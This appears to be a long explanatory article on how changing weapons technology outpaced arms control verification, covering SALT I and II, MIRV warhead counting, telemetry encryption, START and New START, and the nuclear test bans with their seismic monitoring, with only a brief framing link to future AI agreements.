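# Arms control verification overtaken by changes in weapons technology, and what the record implies for AI agreements

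## What it means for technology to overtake a verification regime

Many arms control agreements, which limit or ban weapons, include some way of checking that the parties comply. A satellite photographs missile silos, a seismic station records an underground explosion, or an inspector compares a chemical plant with its owners' declaration. States use these observations to judge the danger of a nuclear or chemical attack, which works as long as what they observe rises and falls with that danger. New technology can change that relationship, so that a state meets every obligation while the danger grows, or violates one and leaves nothing for the other side to find. Anyone drafting an agreement on artificial intelligence, where the technology changes within months, faces the same problem.

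### The parts of a regime

A verification regime has five parts: a danger, a rule, a unit of account (the thing an agreement counts or limits), a method of monitoring and a judgement. The Interim Agreement of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union, one of the two agreements that make up SALT I, is a simple example. The danger was a nuclear attack with long-range missiles. The rule capped the number of launchers for those missiles, so the unit of account was the launcher, either a silo in the ground or a tube in a submarine. Each side monitored the other with satellites and judged for itself whether the other was complying.

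Negotiators choose what to count partly for convenience. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), a study for the US Congress, attributed the choice to count launchers, rather than missiles or warheads, partly to what the two sides could monitor. A photograph can show a silo, but without physical inspection there is no sure way to tell how many warheads are on the missile inside.

Monitoring is collecting data on the activities an agreement covers, and verification is using those data to judge whether a party is complying. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, divides the process into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Analysts sort and compare the data, and political leaders then decide whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and how to respond. Woolf considers this decision essentially political because treaty wording can be unclear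 and the data nearly always leave some doubt. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, likewise found that success in settling compliance concerns under three treaties often depended on politics rather than technique.

Woolf's five steps deal with compliance and leave out the danger. A government could carry out all five without asking whether the treaty still limits what the government fears.

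Woolf writes that in the past the United States treated an agreement as effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. Verification does not aim at certainty, and this standard deliberately accepts that small violations may go undetected.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, which it uses to check compliance from outside the other state's territory. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes how American reconnaissance satellites took on this role. The CORONA satellites, which first succeeded in August 1960, photographed huge areas in enough detail to find buildings, submarines and aircraft, and from 1963 the GAMBIT satellites photographed a few targets more closely. By 1968 analysts trusted the results enough to report without qualification that the Soviet Union had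 established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. In 1972 the two governments relied on such systems and promised not to interfere with them. They had few alternatives, because Soviet negotiators had long treated inspection on their territory as a pretext for espionage and in 1970 refused to discuss it further (Perry, *The Faces of Verification*, 1977).

On-site inspection, in which inspectors work inside the inspected state, can settle questions that a photograph cannot, but only for the places and times of the visits. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) points out that remote collection is the only option for everything else, and that more intrusive measures are harder to negotiate and cost more to run.

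Breakout is a rapid move beyond an agreement's limits, using capability a state built up beforehand. For example, a state might store spare missiles and leave surplus launchers intact, then combine them. Lowenthal noted that as disarmament shrinks the permitted forces, it takes fewer hidden weapons to upset the balance.

### Four ways of falling behind

A rule may not cover a new weapon. German rockets between the world wars seem to be an example. Dornberger (1963), who led the German Army's rocket group, recalled in *The German V-2* that army ordnance officers began looking into rockets in the autumn of 1929, and that Germany wanted a superior weapon "not prohibited to them by the Treaty of Versailles", the 1919 peace treaty that had disarmed it.

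The treaty's text only partly supports him. Article 165, in the State Department's *Armament, munitions and material*, capped guns, machine guns, trench mortars and rifles, as well as ammunition and equipment. Article 171, which the Mazal Library reproduces, banned poison gas, armoured cars and tanks. Article 201, in the State Department's *Air clauses*, stopped the manufacture and import of aircraft and aircraft engines for six months. None of these three articles mentions rockets. But Article 168, as a Nuremberg trial transcript on PHDN quotes it, controlled arms production generally. It confined the manufacture of "arms, munitions, or any war material" to factories whose locations the Allies had approved, and a military rocket is war material on any ordinary reading.

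Dornberger was also an interested witness, speaking three decades later, and he gave secrecy as one reason the Army did the work on its own premises. A British history of the defence of the United Kingdom, on ibiblio, gives a somewhat different motive, that the ordnance officers hoped rockets would make up for the artillery Versailles had taken away. Either way, the treaty pushed German engineers towards a weapon its drafters had not listed. The Allies avoided this problem in a 1947 peace treaty by reserving the right to amend its list of war material "in the light of subsequent scientific development". The National Library of New Zealand's *Definition and List of War Material* preserves the annex containing that clause.

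Technology can also make a forbidden step unnecessary. SALT I restricted the building of new silos on the reasoning that a state would need more of them to fire more missiles from land. Cold launch, a technique Lowenthal describes, weakens this reasoning. The missile rises clear of the silo before its engine ignites, so the silo survives and a crew can load another missile into it. The Soviet SS-17 and SS-18 worked this way, so one silo could in principle serve several missiles. In 1982 US intelligence agencies still disagreed about how fast Soviet crews could reload, especially in wartime, so this case is possible but unproven. The negotiators of SALT II, which never entered into force, took it seriously enough to prohibit rapid-reload launchers and the storage of surplus missiles at launch sites. Computer simulation poses the same kind of problem for bans on nuclear test explosions.

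A treaty can ban a new weapon without making it subject to routine inspection. Drafters may write a broad ban and then attach a list of named items, because inspectors need something definite to look for. A new poison invented for use in war is banned from the first day, but routine declarations and inspections do not cover it until governments add it to the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has this structure, and the Novichok family of nerve agents was banned but not listed.

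Finally, the signal that monitors rely on can disappear. Building a silo takes months of excavation in one place, which satellites photograph well, but a missile on a vehicle needs no such site. In 1967, as US officials were persuading themselves that they could count Soviet missiles from orbit, most assumed that nobody could reliably identify and count mobile launchers or launchers at sea. Robert Perry recorded this in the second part of William Harris's *Breakout* (1976), a draft study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. A treaty limiting launchers of every kind would have explicitly covered mobile missiles and still left monitors with very little to count. The loss need not be permanent. The United States and the Soviet Union limited mobile missiles in the START treaty of 1991 and wrote monitoring provisions specially for them, which Woolf describes.

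### Cheating and withdrawal

Cheating and withdrawal are both acts of a party. A party cheats when it breaks a rule that applies to it, usually in secret, and withdraws when it openly gives up its obligations, lawfully or not. Hitler repudiated Versailles in March 1935, according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare. Dornberger's group had already flown its A2 rocket in December 1934, and the gap in the treaty's list of weapons had existed for years when Germany openly repudiated the treaty.

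When technology overtakes a verification regime, problems can arise even if every party is honest. If the rules do not cover a new weapon, or forbid a step that is no longer needed, honest parties can still become more dangerous to one another. Better inspection will not help, because there is no violation to find. If the inspection list is out of date, or the signal inspectors relied on has disappeared, honest parties are as safe as before but can no longer confirm it. A dishonest party can also cheat with less risk of detection.

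Real disputes are not always so easy to classify. SALT I allowed each side to enlarge the dimensions of its silos by up to 15 percent. The United States added a unilateral statement, which the Soviet Union never accepted, that increasing a missile's volume by 30 percent or more would breach the spirit of the agreement. The Soviet Union then replaced its SS-11 missile with the SS-19, kept within the silo limit and ignored the American statement. Many in Washington saw a violation. James Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, told a Senate subcommittee in March 1975 that it was a violation of an American interpretation of an American statement, and added, "I am not sure what binding force that has on the Soviets." Perry, who tells the story in *Breakout*, concluded that the Soviet Union had kept to the letter of the agreement. On that reading, the fault was in the agreed text, which set no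 binding limit on the increase in missile volume that worried the Americans.

Plain non-compliance is also a serious problem. Better treaty wording would not have stopped the sharp decline in Russian compliance with long-standing commitments that the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* reports in recent years.

### Verification and warning

Harris wrote the first part of *Breakout* for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and the US government released it in June 2025. In it he separates verification from warning, two jobs that officials tended to run together. Verification is finding out whether a state complies with an agreement. Warning is the search for threats to security and strategic stability, whether or not anyone has broken a provision. These threats include dangers that grow under full compliance, such as the unexpected effects of technical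 developments that the agreement permits. Harris added a third job, breakout warning, which is the search for signs of the hazards that would follow if an agreement lapsed, or if a party renounced it or violated it on a massive scale.

The distinction had legal consequences. In the 1972 agreements each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal things, but Harris read both promises as applying only to verifying what the agreements themselves limited. On his reading, a state could lawfully hide almost everything else, including much of what mattered most: breakthroughs in missile defence, progress in hunting submarines, and the accuracy of warheads. He concluded that the legally protected indicators were "a declining share" of those that affected strategic stability.

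The support for this striking claim is fairly thin. The text is a preliminary draft for comment and, according to its preface, had not gone through RAND's usual editorial and peer review. One page contains little more than a note to add further evidence. Harris based the word "declining" on reasoning about treaty terms and a handful of examples, not on a count over time. He had help from the offices that ran American reconnaissance programmes, and he recommended more investment in warning, which those offices would presumably have welcomed. Perry similarly wrote in a 1977 paper that the checks of 1972 suited the weapons of the mid-1960s and that only explicitly defined weapons and activities fell under control. But Perry had written the other half of *Breakout*, so his paper is hardly independent confirmation.

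Other analysts found the same narrowness reassuring. In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University argued that verification need only cover the features of Soviet forces that a treaty provision covers. It could therefore use less precise data than military intelligence needs, and they considered American monitoring more than good enough. They may well have been right that the United States could catch a significant violation of SALT II, but this doesn't address Harris's worry, because a monitor who needs to look at less will also learn less about everything outside the treaty.

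Harris did offer a reason why the protected share might shrink. He argued that as concealment improves, negotiators are tempted to limit whatever they can verify, even where other things matter more for stability. His example, from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's own publication on verification, was that a limit on the number of launchers is easier to monitor than a limit on the type of warhead they carry. By the time he wrote, both countries were deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), meaning that one missile carried several warheads, each able to hit a separate target. Under SALT I, a launcher for such a missile still counted as one launcher.

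## The counted unit: launchers and multiple-warhead missiles under SALT I

The Interim Agreement of 1972 mostly limited construction. In the text, reprinted by the National Academies, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to start building additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, although each could finish the silos it had already begun. The agreement gave no figure for these launchers, but in effect it held the United States at 1,054 and the Soviet Union at 1,618, according to the US Defense Department's history *SALT II: The Quest for Stability*. Other histories give a slightly different Soviet number. A protocol set figures for submarines, allowing the United States up to 710 missile tubes on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. For each tube above 656 for the United States or 740 for the Soviet Union, the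 country had to give up one older launcher, so the combined land and sea totals stayed at about 1,710 American and 2,360 Soviet launchers.

The agreement did not cover bombers or mobile land-based launchers. The American delegation had proposed banning mobile launchers but settled for a statement that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The agreement expressly allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles, and it did not limit the number of warheads a missile could carry. The Defense Department's historians explain the higher Soviet ceiling as compensation for the American lead in warheads, accuracy and MIRV technology. So warheads influenced the ceilings, although the agreement limited only launchers and submarines.

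Satellites could count submarine tubes as well as silos. A submarine at sea is hard to find, but its tubes are part of the hull, and it spends long periods in a shipyard or at a berth. When the American delegation stressed the ban on deliberate concealment, it singled out the places where crews fitted out and berthed submarines, presumably because a roof over a dock would have hidden the tubes. Removing a launcher was also visible. According to Lowenthal, crews blew up a silo and filled it with dirt, or cut the tube section out of a submarine and welded the rest of the hull together. The agreement required each side to begin dismantling its old launchers when the replacement submarine started sea trials, which the other side could also watch for.

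### How one missile carries several warheads

The first long-range missiles carried one warhead each, so counting launchers gave a rough count of warheads. A MIRVed missile carries several warheads on a small powered platform called a bus. After the main rocket stages burn out and drop away, the bus steers onto a course for the first target and releases a reentry vehicle, the heat-resistant shell that holds a warhead. It then changes course and releases the next one towards a different target, repeating this until it is empty.

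The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* summarises a formerly classified history that Daniel Buchonnet wrote at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in 1976. Buchonnet identified 1962 as the key year. By then the weapons laboratories had designed thermonuclear warheads small enough to fit several on one missile, and engineers had built space vehicles that could put several satellites into different orbits. The bus was developed directly from those vehicles. In 1966 the United States decided to enlarge the third stage of its Minuteman missile, and the resulting Minuteman III could lift the extra weight. Each of its warheads yielded about 170 kilotons, compared with 1.2 megatons for the single warhead on the Minuteman I, but greater accuracy made the smaller warhead sufficient against a silo.

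An older design, the multiple reentry vehicle, also put several warheads on one missile but could not aim them separately. The warheads all fell in the same area, so many analysts count them as one.

A MIRVed missile did not need a new launcher. Kieninger (2016) points out in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that the United States had stopped adding land-based missiles at 1,054 but could now double or triple the warheads at its existing sites. Satellite photographs would show the same number of silos before and after.

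MIRVs also let an attacker strike more targets with a fixed number of launchers. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) recounts that American discussions in the late 1970s often assumed the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American land-based missiles by firing as few as 210 of its 1,400. If each of the 210 missiles carried ten warheads, the attacker would have 2,100, or about two for every American silo. With one warhead per missile, the same attack would take 2,100 missiles. That is more than the Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union base in silos, so the limit on launchers would have ruled the attack out.

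The Soviet Union was much further from this capability than Americans feared. Using Soviet archives, Podvig found that Soviet missiles of the late 1970s and early 1980s were considerably less accurate than US intelligence believed. He estimated that even in 1991 the Soviet force barely had the capability that US intelligence had attributed to it a decade earlier.

### Warhead numbers from 1969 to 1980

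In June 1972 Alexander Haig, deputy to National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, to explain why the United States had accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. According to Kieninger, Haig told him that the 1,710 American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side. The comparison held only until the Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs.

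Haig's figures do not match the best public count for that year. Norris, Arkin and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, a working paper from the Natural Resources Defense Council, give launchers and warheads separately for each type of force. Adding their land-based and submarine missiles together, and leaving out bombers, produces these totals:

| End of year | US missile launchers | US missile warheads | Soviet missile launchers | Soviet missile warheads |
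|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1,274 | 1,247 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1976 | 1,710 | 6,832 | 2,388 | 2,909 |
| 1980 | 1,646 | 7,040 | 2,388 | 6,912 |

By this count, the number of warheads on American missiles passed 5,900 during 1975. Haig may have been describing the force with all the planned MIRVs in place. His Soviet figure is harder to explain, since it is well above all of these counts of Soviet warheads for 1972.

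In 1969 the United States had almost exactly one warhead per launcher. The exceptions were ten Minuteman missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, for sending launch orders in a nuclear war. By 1980 it had more than four warheads per launcher and slightly fewer launchers than in 1969. The Soviet ratio stayed close to one until 1974, when the first Soviet missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) entered service, and then rose to almost three. Including those on bombers, American warheads rose from 7,601 at the end of 1972 to 10,608 at the end of 1980, and Soviet warheads rose from 2,573 to 7,480.

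Nearly all the American growth in missile warheads after 1972 came during the five years that the Interim Agreement was formally in force. About two-thirds of the Soviet growth came between the end of 1977 and the end of 1980, when the agreement had expired but both governments had said they would keep observing it.

The Pentagon's published series is lower than these figures throughout, with 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads in mid-1972 and 9,000 and 7,000 at the start of 1981. Norris and colleagues attribute the difference partly to bombers, whose real loads the Pentagon did not want to reveal, and partly to reserve weapons. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran 1997) revised the data, but its Soviet totals for 1972 and 1980 changed by fewer than 30 warheads. The two series differ in their levels, especially for the United States, but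 both show the Soviet total nearly tripling.

The Soviet warhead numbers are uncertain, however, because Norris and Cochran did not know how many warheads each Soviet missile carried, and they wrote that US intelligence was not certain either. They assumed that each missile carried as many as it could, or as many as the treaties credited to it, though they thought it unlikely that every missile did. American forecasts were also poor, even though analysts knew how many silos the Soviet Union had. According to Podvig, some intelligence projections had the Soviet Union reaching as many as 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, more than twice the 6,420 that Norris and colleagues give for 1985.

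Some officials at the time thought that warheads, like launchers, were the wrong unit to count. At a breakfast meeting in August 1974, Kissinger suggested giving the Soviet Union an advantage in launchers in exchange for an American advantage in MIRVed ones. Schlesinger rejected the idea. According to the Defense Department's history, he argued that a lead in MIRVs was worth little if the missiles lacked accuracy and throw weight (the payload a missile can carry). The new Poseidon submarine missile carried many warheads, but they were too small and inaccurate to destroy a silo. Others in his department thought accuracy was the underlying problem, because a more accurate missile needs neither a large warhead nor a large payload.

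They had a point, but accuracy is far harder to observe than a silo. American analysts estimated that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would typically land within 220 to 280 metres of the target. Podvig shows that Soviet planners, working from their own test results, put the figure at 350 to 400 metres. A treaty limit on accuracy would have addressed Schlesinger's fear more directly, but the United States would have misjudged Soviet compliance.

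### Testing, production and deployment

A state has to test, manufacture and deploy a new missile before it can threaten anyone with it. Negotiators could in principle have limited MIRVs at any of these stages, but some stages are easier to observe from outside than others.

Production is the hardest stage to observe. Lowenthal notes that a satellite can detect raw materials arriving at a factory and workers changing shifts, but cannot identify the product unless it leaves the building in view. Deployment is only partly visible, because satellites can see a silo but cannot count the warheads inside. Flight tests are much easier to observe. The missile travels a long way in the open, and American radars and other sensors could detect a bus releasing reentry vehicles even when the flight stayed over Soviet territory. Tests are also hard to avoid. Harold Brown, Secretary of Defense under President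 Carter, told the Senate in 1979 that a weapon needed 20 to 30 tests before its owner could consider it reliable, and that the United States could monitor enough of them to learn what it needed for verification.

A ban on MIRV flight tests would therefore have been the easiest kind to check, but it would have been most useful before either side had finished testing. Once a missile has completed its 20 or 30 test flights, its owner needs only an occasional launch to confirm that it still works. A ban at that stage would leave the weapon in place, though it might slowly reduce confidence in it.

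This opportunity was brief. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968. Time's *Arms Control* reported that advocates of disarmament were pleading for a moratorium on the tests in late 1969, two weeks before the SALT negotiations opened. The first Minuteman III missiles went on alert in August 1970, and the first submarine with Poseidon missiles went on patrol in March 1971. By the time Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in May 1972, a test ban would have left the United States with working MIRVs in its silos and submarines while preventing the Soviet Union from completing its own, so Moscow had little apparent reason to accept one. A ban on producing or deploying MIRVs would have been more even-handed, but satellites could not have verified it, which was one of several reasons the two governments agreed to no ban.

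### Counting by type

The two countries signed SALT II in 1979. It used tests, which each side could observe, to decide how to count deployed missiles, whose warheads were hidden in silos. The Federation of American Scientists, an American research group, reproduces the treaty with its agreed statements. If either side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if some carried a single warhead. If a side had developed and tested a type of launcher for such a missile, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, except those at test and training sites.

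This rule was necessary because the Soviet Union had tested three of its missiles, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, both with one warhead and with several. The United States argued that nobody could tell from outside which version was in a given silo, so each side had to assume it was the one with several warheads. Lowenthal quotes the slogan for this, "Once MIRVed, all MIRVed", and says that the Soviet negotiators eventually accepted it. The treaty limited each side to 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles, of which at most 820 could be on land, according to the text at the American Presidency Project.

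The negotiators also made the parties create visible differences where none existed. Launchers for MIRVed missiles that either side built or converted after the treaty took effect had to look different on the outside from other launchers. Similarly, the Soviet Union promised to alter 31 tanker planes, which were versions of a heavy bomber, so that satellites could see they could not perform a bomber's mission. For two existing Soviet missile fields, at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the treaty instead counted every launcher toward the MIRV total.

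SALT II also prohibited testing or deploying any existing type of land-based missile with more reentry vehicles than the largest number already tested on that type. The parties recorded those maximums as seven for Minuteman III, fourteen for Poseidon and ten for the SS-18.

The recorded maximums were not always the true ones. Lowenthal mentions reports that the Soviet Union had tested the SS-18 in a way that would allow it to dispense fourteen re-entry vehicles. The American Trident C-4 submarine missile was recorded with seven, although it was designed for eight and the Navy intended to deploy it with eight. Norris and Cochran explain that the record counted only vehicles that a missile had actually released by 1 May 1979, not simulated releases. For later tests, the treaty counted every manoeuvre to aim and release a vehicle, whether or not the bus released one.

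### What over-counting costs

Counting by type caused little trouble while the treaty limited only launchers. A Minuteman III counted once under the SALT II ceiling whether it carried three warheads or seven. Counting by type became difficult when governments wanted to limit warheads directly. In May 1982 President Reagan proposed limiting each side to 5,000 warheads on at most 850 missiles, with no more than 2,500 of the warheads on land-based missiles. Lowenthal worked out what would happen if each missile counted as carrying the most warheads it had been tested with.

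| Missile | Number deployed | Warheads as deployed | Warheads at tested maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US) | 550 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
| Poseidon (US) | 320 | 2,880–3,200 | 4,480 |
| SS-18 (Soviet) | 308 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

The 550 Minuteman III missiles carried three warheads each, a total of 1,650, well under the proposed limit of 2,500. But the United States had tested the missile with seven warheads, and counting seven for each missile gives 3,850. To comply under that count, it would have had to keep no more than 357 Minuteman IIIs and no other land-based missiles, even though those 357 would have carried only 1,071 warheads.

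The rule, meant to make the limit verifiable, could also have made the nuclear balance less stable. It would have given both sides a reason to add warheads, because a missile counted as carrying seven could be loaded with seven at no loss under the treaty. The 357 missiles could then have carried 2,499 warheads, about 850 more than the original 550 missiles carried. Each side would also have had fewer launchers, leaving an attacker fewer targets to destroy. Lowenthal warned that this could make a first strike look more likely to succeed.

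In SALT II the United States had promised not to test or deploy the Minuteman III with more than three warheads. Lowenthal doubted that either side would accept such a promise once the totals were much lower and breakout was easier. The alternative was to allow inspections, but in 1982 he thought the Soviet Union would probably refuse them and the United States might too.

### Telemetry, a signal the other side controls

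Counting by type depends on observing tests. Part of what the United States learned from Soviet tests came from telemetry, the measurements of its own performance that a missile transmits to engineers on the ground during a test flight. American analysts used intercepted telemetry in complex calculations to estimate throw weight, which they could not get from radar alone.

A country cannot keep its silos from being seen, but it can encrypt its missile telemetry, and its own engineers can still read all the data because they hold the key. SALT I's ban on deliberate concealment offered little protection against encryption, because the agreement did not limit warheads or throw weight.

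SALT II relied on this signal far more. It allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. Among other criteria, a missile counted as new if it differed from existing missiles by more than five percent in any of length, diameter, launch weight or throw weight. Monitors need good data from the missile in flight to detect differences that small.

The two sides settled on a partial ban. Under SALT II, each could transmit telemetry in any form, including encrypted, but could not deliberately deny information when this would impede verification of the treaty. However, a monitor who cannot decode a transmission cannot easily prove that it contained something relevant. If one side thought the other had violated this rule, it could raise the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body for compliance questions. Lowenthal stresses that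 the Commission was a forum for negotiation and did not issue rulings.

Encryption probably did limited damage to verification at first. Critics often accused the Soviet Union of encrypting test data to frustrate verification, but American officials denied that encryption had this effect. Encryption also hides throw weight much better than it hides the number of reentry vehicles, which sensors can observe directly. The count of MIRVed missiles could therefore still be verified fairly reliably, but encryption was a greater threat to verifying the newer limits on weight and size.

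### From attributed warheads to actual ones

The START treaty of 1991 limited warheads directly, to 6,000 for each side, but still did not count them individually. In the text at the Federation of American Scientists, the limit applies to warheads "attributed" to deployed missiles and bombers. Each type of missile had an agreed number of warheads, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that many. Neither side could test or deploy a missile with more reentry vehicles than its attributed number.

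The attributed number could be much closer to the real load than SALT II's tested maximum. The Arms Control Association lists 1,500 accountable warheads on the 500 Minuteman III missiles the United States had in September 1990. That is three per missile rather than seven, so the over-counting in Lowenthal's example had disappeared.

Better access made this possible. START gave inspectors the right to visit missile bases, choose a missile and check that it carried no more reentry vehicles than its attributed number. It also banned encrypting telemetry in most flight tests and required each side to give the other recordings of the data. The Soviet Union accepted these warhead inspections only in its last months. The fix that Lowenthal had considered politically doubtful in 1982 took nine years to negotiate, and START did not enter into force until December 1994, 22 years after the Interim Agreement.

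New START, in force from 2011 until its expiry in 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. For missiles, the warhead limit applied to the number actually on board, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) explains. A State Department fact sheet, *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, contrasts this with START, which had treated a launcher as "considered to contain" a missile. Under New START, two identical missiles could count differently, and inspectors checked the number its owner had declared for a particular missile. The total therefore changed with everyday operations. In September 2015 the United States declared 1,538 warheads, 105 fewer than a year earlier, and *United States nuclear forces, 2016* attributes most of the decrease to fluctuations in the operational force.

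Even this count treated each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many. SALT II had allowed up to 20 long-range cruise missiles on a single B-52.

SALT II counted each missile at its tested maximum, which overstated the number of warheads on board but took account of how many it could carry. New START counted the warheads actually on board, which was accurate but again left out the empty spaces where more could be added. In 2010 the United States decided to reduce its land-based missiles to one warhead each, but the Federation of American Scientists' *New Detailed Data For US Nuclear Forces Counted Under New START Treaty* points out that the country kept the ability to put the others back. In September 2012 it had 449 of these missiles deployed. With one warhead each, they would count as 449 warheads, and restoring all of them to three would raise the total to 1,347 without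 adding a missile or a silo.

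## The forbidden step: nuclear explosions and simulation under the test bans

SALT I limited launchers, which stood in plain view for years. A nuclear test ban instead forbids a step in developing a warhead. The reasoning resembles the case for banning MIRV flight tests, because designers need the step and outsiders can detect it. *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* (Garwin 1997) gives figures for how many nuclear explosions went into developing each new model of warhead: typically about six for the United States and reportedly about 22 for France. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, argued that a complete ban served American security.

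A ban on nuclear explosions slows the development of new warheads only while designers have no other way to learn whether a design works. Since the 1990s, the United States has spent billions of dollars a year on alternatives to explosive testing, mainly to maintain its existing warheads.

### Where testing went after each ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Governments wanted both to reduce radioactive pollution and to curb the arms race (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*). The treaty did not restrict underground tests, so those continued.

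The move underground did much more for the first aim than for the second. The US National Academy of Sciences committee report *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) dates the warhead designs then in the US stockpile to the 1970s and early 1980s, so American designers developed all of them after the 1963 treaty, using underground tests. Progress did level off in those years, but the report attributes this to designs approaching limits set by the laws of physics.

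In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same cap to explosions for civil engineering, so that neither side could pass off a large weapon test as an excavation. Both countries kept testing below the cap, which was not very restrictive because the yield of a Minuteman III warhead was only slightly above it.

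A limit on yield is also harder to check than a ban, because monitors have to estimate the size of an explosion as well as detect it, and the same yield can produce a stronger or weaker signal depending on the surrounding rock. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the 1974 treaty was still stalled in the US Senate during the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

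The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", with no exception for any environment or yield. It covers civilian as well as military explosions, and President Clinton signed it on 24 September 1996, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes. The treaty has never entered into force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

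### What counts as zero

Negotiators agreed that the permitted yield should be zero, but zero was hard to define. Any lump of plutonium undergoes a little fission by itself. Garwin calculated that a large power reactor releases the energy of about 17 megatons of explosive a year, yet this is not considered an explosion because the release is steady. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The Clinton administration told the Senate that a formal definition was unnecessary and would cause problems, and instead listed examples of permitted activities.

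The United States proposed a working rule, which the other nuclear-armed states have largely followed. It prohibits any explosive experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. In a chain reaction, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. If N is the number of neutrons at a given moment, its rate of change is

dN/dt = αN

where α depends on the material and on how tightly the experiment compresses it. When α is positive, the neutrons multiply and the reaction is supercritical. When α is negative, they die out and it is subcritical. An experiment complies if α never rises above zero, however briefly. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use conventional explosives to compress plutonium while keeping α negative throughout, usually inside a sealed vessel in an underground chamber.

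The United States had once drawn this line at a higher yield. During a testing moratorium from 1958 to 1961, it carried out more than 40 experiments with nuclear yields limited to the equivalent of two kilograms of high explosive, mainly to check that warheads would not produce a nuclear explosion in an accident. The 1996 treaty prohibits such experiments. Garwin saw little loss in this because he thought they had no value for developing new designs, whether for an established nuclear power or a newcomer.

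The United States reads the treaty as allowing laser fusion, which releases nuclear energy very quickly by using lasers to heat and compress a tiny pellet of hydrogen fuel inside a chamber. Garwin wrote that scientists hoped to get as much as 100 megajoules from each shot at the National Ignition Facility, then a planned laser laboratory in California. That is equivalent to about 25 kilograms of high explosive, well above the old ceiling of two kilograms. He did not regard laser fusion as a route to a weapon, because a device that needs a laser the size of a football field would be useless in battle.

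### How the network detects an explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the International Monitoring System, although the treaty is not in force. In February 2026 the network had 307 of its planned 337 facilities (CTBTO, 2026). Its seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The organisation sends the readings to a data centre, which shares raw and analysed data with member states. The CTBTO had about $100 million for this work in 2020, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

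The seismic stations usually provide the first evidence of an underground test. Analysts distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing the proportions of compression waves and shear waves, which differ because an explosion pushes rock outward in all directions while an earthquake is a slip along a fault. Seismic data cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical, so a leak of radioactive gas is much stronger evidence of a nuclear test. The treaty also allows short-notice on-site inspections, but only once it is in force.

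The CTBTO says the network can currently detect explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb, and that it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests (CTBTO 2026). De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues give a lower threshold of 100 tons worldwide and less in some regions. A tester can try to muffle the signal by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling.

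A computer simulation does not shake the ground or release radioactive gas, so none of the four technologies can detect it. A subcritical experiment sets off only a small chemical explosion inside a container. An illegal test with a nuclear yield equivalent to one kilogram of TNT would be almost as hard to detect, because it would release 500,000 times less energy than the smallest explosion the CTBTO can be confident of identifying. At this scale the network cannot distinguish compliance from a violation. Satellites can photograph new buildings and tunnels at a test site, but those are also used for permitted experiments.

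### Stockpile stewardship

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. The Department of Energy then set up a stockpile stewardship programme to keep warheads reliable through simulation and laboratory experiments, without explosive tests. In 1997 Garwin expected it to cost about $4.5 billion a year for the next five years.

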